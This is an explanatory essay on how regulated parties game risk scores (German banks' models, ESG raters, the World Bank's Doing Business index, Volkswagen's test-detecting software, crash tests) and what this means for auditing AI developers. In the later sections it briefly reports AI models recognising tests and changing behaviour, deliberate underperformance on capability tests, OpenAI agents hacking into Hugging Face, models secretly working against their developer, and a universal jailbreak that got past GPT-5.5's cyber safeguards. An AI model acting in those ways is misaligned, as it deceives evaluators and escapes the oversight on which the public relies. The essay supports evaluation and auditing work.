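Ratings of AI companies and models are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce risk. Banks, governments and carmakers have been subject to consequential scores for much longer, so researchers and investigators have had time to find out how people responded.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, to absorb losses when borrowers default. Banks generally want this requirement to be low. From 2007, the international Basel II rules let large German banks base the requirement on their own risk models. A bank's model estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The regulators' formula turned that estimate into a risk weight, and the bank needed capital worth 8% of the loan multiplied by the weight.

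Supervisors had to approve each model first, and a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared predicted and actual defaults at 45 banks between 2008 and 2012. On loans where the estimate determined the capital requirement, the banks predicted that 1.8% would default, and 2.6% did. The same banks also had loans that had not yet moved to the new rules, where a low estimate did not reduce the capital requirement. They predicted that 2.6% of those would default, and 2.2% did.

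The two groups of borrowers might have differed, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from several of these banks. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected the bank's capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Yet the banks charged more interest on the loans under the new rules, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests they knew about the risk.

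Under the regulators' formula, a small cut in estimated risk reduces required capital most when the borrower is among the safest. The estimates for these borrowers were also the least accurate.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, by estimate | Capital per €100, by actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
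| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more.

Behn and colleagues found that the error was larger on loans issued after the rules took effect. They found no sign that banks lowered their risk estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors would probably have noticed, and they do not allege fraud. Banks may have left out unfavourable information that depends on judgement, such as doubts about a company's managers. A more innocent explanation is that the bank with the most optimistic model of a borrower tends to win that borrower's business, so it ends up with the loans whose risk its model underestimates.

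The approved models ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately than the others did, but their estimates of the overall risk were too low. As with the two tests of cheating in AI models, the rankings were more reliable than the percentages.

Supervisors also had less information than the researchers, because they assessed one model at a time and didn't see the interest rates. In a portfolio of 1,000 independent loans, a predicted default rate of 1.8% means about 18 defaults, and an actual rate of 2.6% means 26. The gap is only about two standard deviations, so a bank could plausibly attribute it to bad luck. Behn and colleagues had nearly 238,000 yearly records of loans under the new rules, from the German central bank's credit register.

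The later Basel III rules set a minimum for banks' default estimates and limit how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement below the standard one. These limits are crude, since they can also raise the requirement for a bank whose loans are safe, but they cap what a bank can gain from an optimistic model even if nobody can prove the model wrong. The European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models in 2017, with more than 200 on-site inspections. Behn and colleagues doubt that replacing the banks' models with the supervisors' own would have solved the problem, because banks would adapt to those too, as Goodhart's law predicts.

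### Sustainability raters who disagreed about the facts

Investors use ESG ratings to judge companies' environmental, social and governance records. ESG agencies base these ratings on company reports, questionnaires and other sources. Unlike credit-rating agencies, they are paid by investors, so companies can't shop around for the best grade. This prevents one kind of gaming, but the agencies' ratings still disagree with one another.

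*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of 924 companies. The average correlation between two agencies was 0.54, whereas credit ratings correlate at about 0.99. The paper split the disagreement into three parts: scope (which topics an agency covers), measurement (how it scores a company on a topic) and weight (how much the topic counts).

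They first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety. An indicator with no counterpart at another agency got its own category. For each company, they then averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get one score per agency in that category.

Next, they estimated each agency's weights by finding the non-negative weights that best reproduced its published ratings from the category scores. These weighted sums explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings, so they reasonably approximate the agencies' real formulas.

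With the scores and weights in hand, the difference between two agencies' ratings of a company can be split like this:

difference = scope + measurement + weight

Suppose two hypothetical agencies rate the same company, with every score measured in points above or below the average company.

| | Agency A's score | Agency A's weight | Agency B's score | Agency B's weight | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
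| Water | +20 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Labour | +10 | 0.2 | −5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | +15 | 0.2 | not covered | none | none |
| Total | +17 | | −3 | | |

The ratings are 20 points apart. Scope accounts for 3 of those points, because only A covers lobbying, which adds 3 to its total (15 × 0.2). For the topics that both agencies cover, Berg and colleagues estimate one set of weights that fits the two agencies jointly. With the shared weights in this example, A's total for water and labour is 14 and B's is −2. Since the weights are identical, this 16-point difference must come from measurement. The agencies' different weights account for the remaining point.

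Berg and colleagues did this for all 924 companies and all 15 pairs of agencies, and calculated how much each part contributed to the variation in the differences. On average, measurement contributed 56%, scope 38% and weight 6%.

Some of the measurement disagreement concerned facts that anyone can look up. The agencies' scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board had a correlation of only 0.59. An agency that scored a company well in one category also tended to score it well in others, a halo effect that explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. This may happen because analysts form an overall impression of a company, or because some agencies won't give a good score on a question the company left blank.

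The split depends partly on the method. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement, though weight stayed minor. The 6% measures how far these six agencies' weights drove their ratings apart when nobody had chosen the weights to get a particular company over a threshold, so it doesn't show that an index builder can ignore weights.

The study didn't test for gaming, but Berg and colleagues note that an executive whose pay depends on one rating could improve that rating while neglecting important issues it doesn't capture. More agreement between ratings wouldn't necessarily help. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because doing so would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. The European Union chose to regulate the rating agencies instead. Its law, which has applied since July 2026, requires them to disclose more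 about their methods but leaves them free to choose those methods.

### An index whose owner changed the data

Until 2021, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank's own team assessed the data and decided how much credit a reform deserved, so a government couldn't earn credit just by reporting a good result. But the Bank needed funding from some of the governments it ranked, and it sold advice to some of them, including advice on the conditions the ranking measured.

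In October 2017, a manager approved the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* for printing with China in 85th place, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member countries. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened next. The Bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate.

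Aides to the Bank's president asked how China would rank if its score included data for Hong Kong. It would have ranked 70th. According to the investigation, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for a simulation that used only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results. That didn't work either, because the same change would have raised the scores of China's competitors.

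A few of the team's leaders then looked for individual data points they could plausibly question. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. For example, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and because it was unique to China, the change didn't affect any other country's data. Together, the changes added almost a point to China's score and returned the country to 78th place. In 2019, after a check had found Jordan's data correct, staff also raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it past Jordan on a list of the most improved countries.

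Recomputing the published ranking would not have exposed any of this. Even someone who examined the three changes might have accepted each as a reasonable judgement. They were manipulation because staff had started with the rank they wanted and then looked for reasons, which only internal records and witnesses could show.

Paul Romer, a former World Bank official responsible for the 2017 edition, had raised concerns about the rankings in January 2018. His *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* says he had worried about how easily people could manipulate them. He resigned that month, and the Center for Global Development recounts that the issue went away until another whistleblower, from inside the team, came forward in 2020. The World Bank paused the next edition and ordered several reviews and audits. WilmerHale's lawyers collected about five million documents, read 80,000 of them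 and interviewed more than three dozen people. The lawyers may still have missed something, because the Bank wiped employees' phones when employees left or replaced their phones.

The World Bank discontinued the index in September 2021. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, in a statement quoted by the economist Niepelt in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her in her post. The Bank's replacement index, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and gives separate scores without the overall ranking that caused the most trouble. A government can still lobby for a better score on one part.

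### Software that detected the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests in the laboratory, where a car runs on rollers while the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Carmakers ran most of these tests themselves and submitted the results to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them during normal driving.

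Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the work, expecting to show that diesel cars sold in America were clean. In the results, published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road too, so road conditions alone couldn't explain the excess.

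This still didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. It said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

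The European Union was already developing a road test, and made it compulsory for new car models from September 2017. The first version allowed cars to emit about twice as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in the laboratory, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Road tests are also less repeatable than tests on rollers, since traffic, weather and hills vary. But because a road test looks like normal driving, a carmaker can't easily write software that turns on the emission controls only during the test.

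### Crash tests and the side nobody tested

Crash ratings have worked better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes ratings from poor to good. It generally buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send a specially strengthened one.

In 2012, the IIHS introduced a test in which the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Only three of the first 11 cars tested were rated good or acceptable. Over the next four years, manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those then got a good rating.

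In 2016, the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side.

| Passenger-side result, 2016 | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

In the RAV4, the structure was pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had been into the driver's in the original test. Some manufacturers had strengthened the driver's side more than the passenger's. The IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, and drivers were better protected, so it is hard to call this cheating. But a good rating was weaker evidence of the whole car's safety than a buyer might have assumed.

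The IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made it a condition of its highest award for 2018 models. In the first round, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. The results show that good protection on both sides was feasible, but they don't measure how much any one model improved, because these were different cars from the seven SUVs. The same problem later appeared in the back seat. Protection in the front had improved faster than in the back, so in 2022 the IIHS added a rear dummy to an older frontal test.

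Crash ratings are persuasive because researchers can compare them with deaths on the road. The IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

### What carries over to AI

The bank and Volkswagen cases support checking a developer's evidence against something the developer doesn't control. Behn and colleagues had records of later defaults, and the West Virginia researchers had emissions measurements from the road. For the bank's chatbot, the equivalent would be to sample its conversations with real customers and see how often it gives harmful answers. Privacy makes this harder than testing a car on the road, and sampling only works for failures common enough to appear in the sample.

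The ESG study suggests that AI index builders should spend more effort on how they measure a risk than on refining its weight. Gray Swan and CheatBench, for example, already measure different cheating rates for the same version of Claude. *Doing Business* is a reason to record every change an index builder makes after seeing the first results, particularly if the builder sells services to the companies it grades.

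Crash ratings are harder to copy for AI. The institute measures a physical outcome, such as how far the structure moved or how much force the dummy took, while someone testing an AI system for manipulation must first decide what counts as manipulation. A car also changes little after the test, apart from wear and the occasional software update, whereas a developer can change a chatbot within days, after which its old score may be out of date.

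Gaps in testing are also easier to guess for cars than for AI systems. A car has two sides and a limited number of seats, while people can use a general-purpose AI system for almost anything. When the IIHS found that the passenger's side was weak, it knew which test to add. An AI tester who adds one new kind of attack has no comparable idea of how many other kinds are left to test.

AI testing has some advantages over crash testing. Each crash test destroys a car, but testers can run a model thousands of times and repeat a failed test exactly if they control the model's version and settings. A developer may also fix a fault much faster than a carmaker can redesign a body. Cheating can arise differently too. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, whereas an AI model may recognize a test and change its behavior without anyone having intended it. Intent matters when deciding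 whether to punish the developer, but the customer gets a misleading test result either way.

AI differs most from these industries in its record of past harm. Road deaths and loan defaults are common enough to show whether a score predicts them, but the gravest AI harms, such as a system helping someone cause mass casualties, have few or no past cases. Suppose ten developers each claim that their systems have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the true chance for each developer is 1 in 1,000. There would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years (0.999^100), so an uneventful decade would be almost no evidence that the developers were right.

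A regulator that lets AI developers estimate their own risk could borrow the limits that Basel III put on banks' models, so that a developer's estimate could reduce its safety duties only to a fixed minimum. The minimum would be partly arbitrary, because AI has no equivalent of loan default rates to base it on, but a developer would gain less from an estimate that nobody can check.

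## What outside auditors can verify

The developer holds most of the evidence behind a risk index, so an outside auditor can check a score only as far as the developer, or a law, gives access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits in which a third party uses confidential information to check a leading developer's claims about safety and security. It also sorts audits into levels by how much confidence they justify, because an "audit" could mean a few weeks of tests or years of monitoring.

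### What an auditor has to see

An auditor first has to know which system the score describes, because a company may change the system prompt, filters or tools for some customers or at some times of day. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for such changes when they make an audit outdated or incomplete. The auditor of the bank's chatbot would therefore need a record of the settings used during the test and a way to compare them with the live product's settings.

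Without that access, outsiders depend on the developer's judgement about which differences matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the model's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with extra parallel computation. OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference could matter. Unless otherwise noted, the results also come from offline tests, not the live service.

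The auditor needs the raw answers as well as the scores. In the full version of the card, OpenAI says that one score came from requests to translate disallowed text, and that its policies permit such translation. That may well be right, but an outsider can confirm it only by reading the answers. The auditor also needs records of every run, including abandoned ones.

Test results can't show whether a company followed its own rules before a release. To check this, an auditor needs release checklists, decision records, incident reports and interviews with staff who can explain where practice differs from the paperwork.

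An audit that starts just before a model's release may come too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI points out that it has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. But a test of an early version doesn't show how the company uses that version internally, or whether its monitoring would catch misbehaviour.

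Auditors also need access after release. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version and settings it depends on, and to lapse automatically after a material change. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. A practical rule for the bank might be to repeat the hacking requests whenever the company changes the model, the system prompt or a filter.

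### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their levels AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their own rough estimates, and the last column applies the levels to a risk index.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it could support in an index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Test results for that system |
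| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, safety documents, interviews across the company | Test results for the live product, and ratings of company practice in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or member of staff, with continuous monitoring | Ratings of the whole company, including its internal use of AI |
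| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Scores that must hold up even if the company is trying to deceive |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If such an auditor tested the bank's chatbot with and without the extra safety filter, they would correctly measure refusal rates of 90% and 60%, but they would have to rely on the company to tell them which setting customers get.

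An AAL-2 auditor would check that the system under test is the one in use, which would probably catch this trick. Auditors at this level also rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can reveal that the company reported only favourable results. They still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

Even a small sample can deter cheating. Suppose a company reports 100 test results, one of them false, and the auditor reruns ten at random. The chance of picking the false one is 10%. In the earlier example with $10 million at stake, a 9% chance of losing the whole reward was enough to make honest repair the better choice. If five of the results are false, the chance of picking at least one is 42% with ten reruns and 84% with 30. This works only if the company can't predict which tests the auditor will choose and actually loses the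 reward when the auditor finds a false result.

AAL-3 would let an auditor detect a large undisclosed training run by accounting for the company's use of computing power. This level would suit an index dimension such as loss of control, because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer sees it. But a company could still fool the auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

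AAL-4 is for situations where nobody trusts the company or where rival states want to verify an agreement. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same claims, and inspectors might take sample chips apart to look for tampering. An entirely new method of evasion could still succeed.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the most capable. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, so for now an index can't rely on audits to rule out deliberate fraud.

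Even an AAL-1 audit could cost more than the bank's $500,000 contract, so audits like these make sense for a handful of leading developers. A customer of a small supplier would do better to test the live product with 200 new requests of its own.

### Signed logs, advance commitments and second teams

An auditor can detect later changes to a test log if the company signs each entry with a digital key and includes a short fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone edits or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This doesn't show that the log was accurate when the company wrote it. For example, the maker of the bank's chatbot could sign every entry from tests of the version with the extra filter, and the log would still describe the wrong product.

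Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, metrics and success criteria before anyone knows the results. If the questions have to stay secret, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the file and release the file later, so anyone can check that it hasn't changed. The company should promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. The auditor can also hide unusual marker text among the questions and later check whether the model has learned it.

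Such promises are easier to keep if neither side can see the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried software that runs an evaluation inside a sealed part of a chip, which keeps both the questions and the model private. So far they have tested it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

The most direct check is for a second team to rerun the tests. The two teams' results will normally differ somewhat by chance. If a chatbot's true refusal rate is 90% and each team draws its own 200 requests, the results will differ by up to about six percentage points in 95% of cases. A difference of six percentage points in refusals changes the total in the bank's index by six points, so the index builder should decide in advance how large a gap would trigger an investigation. The second team should also choose its own settings, or it may repeat the first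 team's mistakes.

### The safeguards that AISI could not verify

In April 2026, AISI, part of the British government, tested the safeguards OpenAI had built to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that took several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

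The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places this issue in the deployed version, while Digital Watch doesn't specify where it was. The location matters because a fault in the deployed version could have affected the public, whereas a fault in a copy supplied to AISI would only have spoiled the test.

OpenAI says it fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the company said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. Its claim could be true, but the public has only the company's word that the new safeguards work, while there is independent evidence that the earlier ones failed.

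If an index's indicator for outside testing recorded only whether a government institute had tested the safeguards, GPT-5.5 would get full credit for a test it failed. A better indicator would record the result, the exact version tested and whether anyone outside the company had tested the repair.

Transformer complains more broadly that developers have no obligation to act on what AISI finds. AISI has considerable technical skill and doesn't depend on OpenAI for funding, but OpenAI could release the model before AISI had checked the fix.

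### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

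METR has fewer such ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the nonprofit accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access and tokens (the units in which they meter model use). METR still needs the companies' cooperation, so a developer could pressure it by threatening to end its access.

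For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried out a shared assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Such a statement is useful to index builders, who otherwise can't tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main problem.

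OpenAI announced its own pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four assessors will examine, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detail on one pilot.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
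| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |

The terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

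Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says the company skipped a test and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can't report the claim without independent evidence. It can still report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The paper calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

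Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and considers the four assessors credible, but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The published terms support this argument, since an ordinary employee can usually talk to colleagues without a list of approved names. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

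Auditors learn little from interviews if employees are afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk, which could make an auditor's interviews less informative even if OpenAI's account is correct.

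The OpenAI pilots seem closest to AAL-2 in duration and access, though each covers only a narrow subject. They could still improve an index considerably. The Systemic Risk Index bases a quarter of its total on one questionnaire about loss of control, whereas Apollo will look for actual attempts by models to undermine their developer during internal use. But developers are hard to compare when they grant different levels of access. One that opens its largest training run to outsiders may look worse than one that opens only its test results, simply because its assessors could see more.

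### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

Developers currently choose their own evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

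Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

The companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because an evaluator could carry valuable methods to a rival. One idea discussed was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make scores harder to compare, since a different team would examine each developer.

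Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, mainly because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the work themselves. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under contract, and AI developers could do the same. An official body would accredit the auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of American public companies.

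When the developer pays, the auditor may be lenient to win the next contract, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other fields often set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. Staying below that level would be hard in such a small industry. A firm that audited all nine companies in the AI Safety Index for equal fees, and did no other work, would get 11% of its income from each.

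They accept that these safeguards may not be enough, and urge the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't tie auditors to the companies they audit. For AAL-3, they insist that someone other than the developer pay for the audit. A buyer of audits can reasonably apply the same principle below AAL-3, at least for a score that decides a large contract.

### The case for public examiners

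The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the American government to do the work first. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes standing teams of federal examiners for the few developers that train the largest models and spend at least $100 million a year on training. The teams would resemble those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the biggest banks.

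An index can easily confuse whether a developer follows its published safety framework with whether that framework is good enough. ARI separates these questions. Private verifiers could eventually help to check the first, but ARI would never delegate the decision on the second. Similarly, an auditor of an index can check a refusal rate, but deciding how high it must be is partly a political choice.

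At first, only government examiners would check developers. Once private verifiers had enough capacity, each developer would also choose an accredited one for each kind of risk. Later, the government could in most cases replace its own examiner with a verifier that it assigned, in addition to the one the developer chose. A marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review.

All fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. The fund alone would not remove the conflict of interest, because a verifier that wants to be chosen again still has a reason to please the developer. The second, assigned verifier is probably the stronger safeguard. ARI adds limits on income from any one developer, compulsory rotation, and restrictions on staff moving between examiners and the companies they examine.

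The best argument for public examiners is that they can act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Under ARI's plan, the government could impose penalties and, in an emergency, halt the development or use of a model. The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

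Supervisors with legal powers can still supervise badly. Bank supervisors, for example, approved models that underestimated defaults. ARI expects that the government can sustain enough expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously. Examiners could also come under political pressure, so the plan ties their powers to published standards and court review.

Both proposals include accredited private auditors under public oversight. They differ mainly on whether private auditors are ready to start now. ARI's caution seems justified where a score has legal consequences, because there are few evaluators and they depend heavily on developers for access. For a voluntary index, waiting for a new federal agency would mean doing without evidence that METR and others can already collect.

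### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also fine developers and require them to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. These powers don't require every developer to hire an auditor each year.

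In the United States, Illinois goes further on regular checks, with annual audits from 2028 under its law SB 315. California's registry of auditors does less, because being listed doesn't prove that an auditor does good work. Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes its November pilots as support for that commitment.

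None of these measures relies on a composite risk score. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the state laws in California, New York and Illinois define frontier models by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, but a developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

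A developer therefore can't avoid these duties by improving its grade on a risk index. In the EU, a developer may have a reason to make a model look less capable than it is, so an auditor there would also have to check for deliberate underperformance on capability tests.

The bank also has to arrange its own checks, since its chatbot may fall below every threshold in the laws. Its contract could allow it to send new test requests to the live product, require the supplier to report changes to the model or its filters, and let the bank end the contract if the refusal rate falls below an agreed level. The right to end the contract matters most, because an auditor's finding changes little unless someone can act on it.
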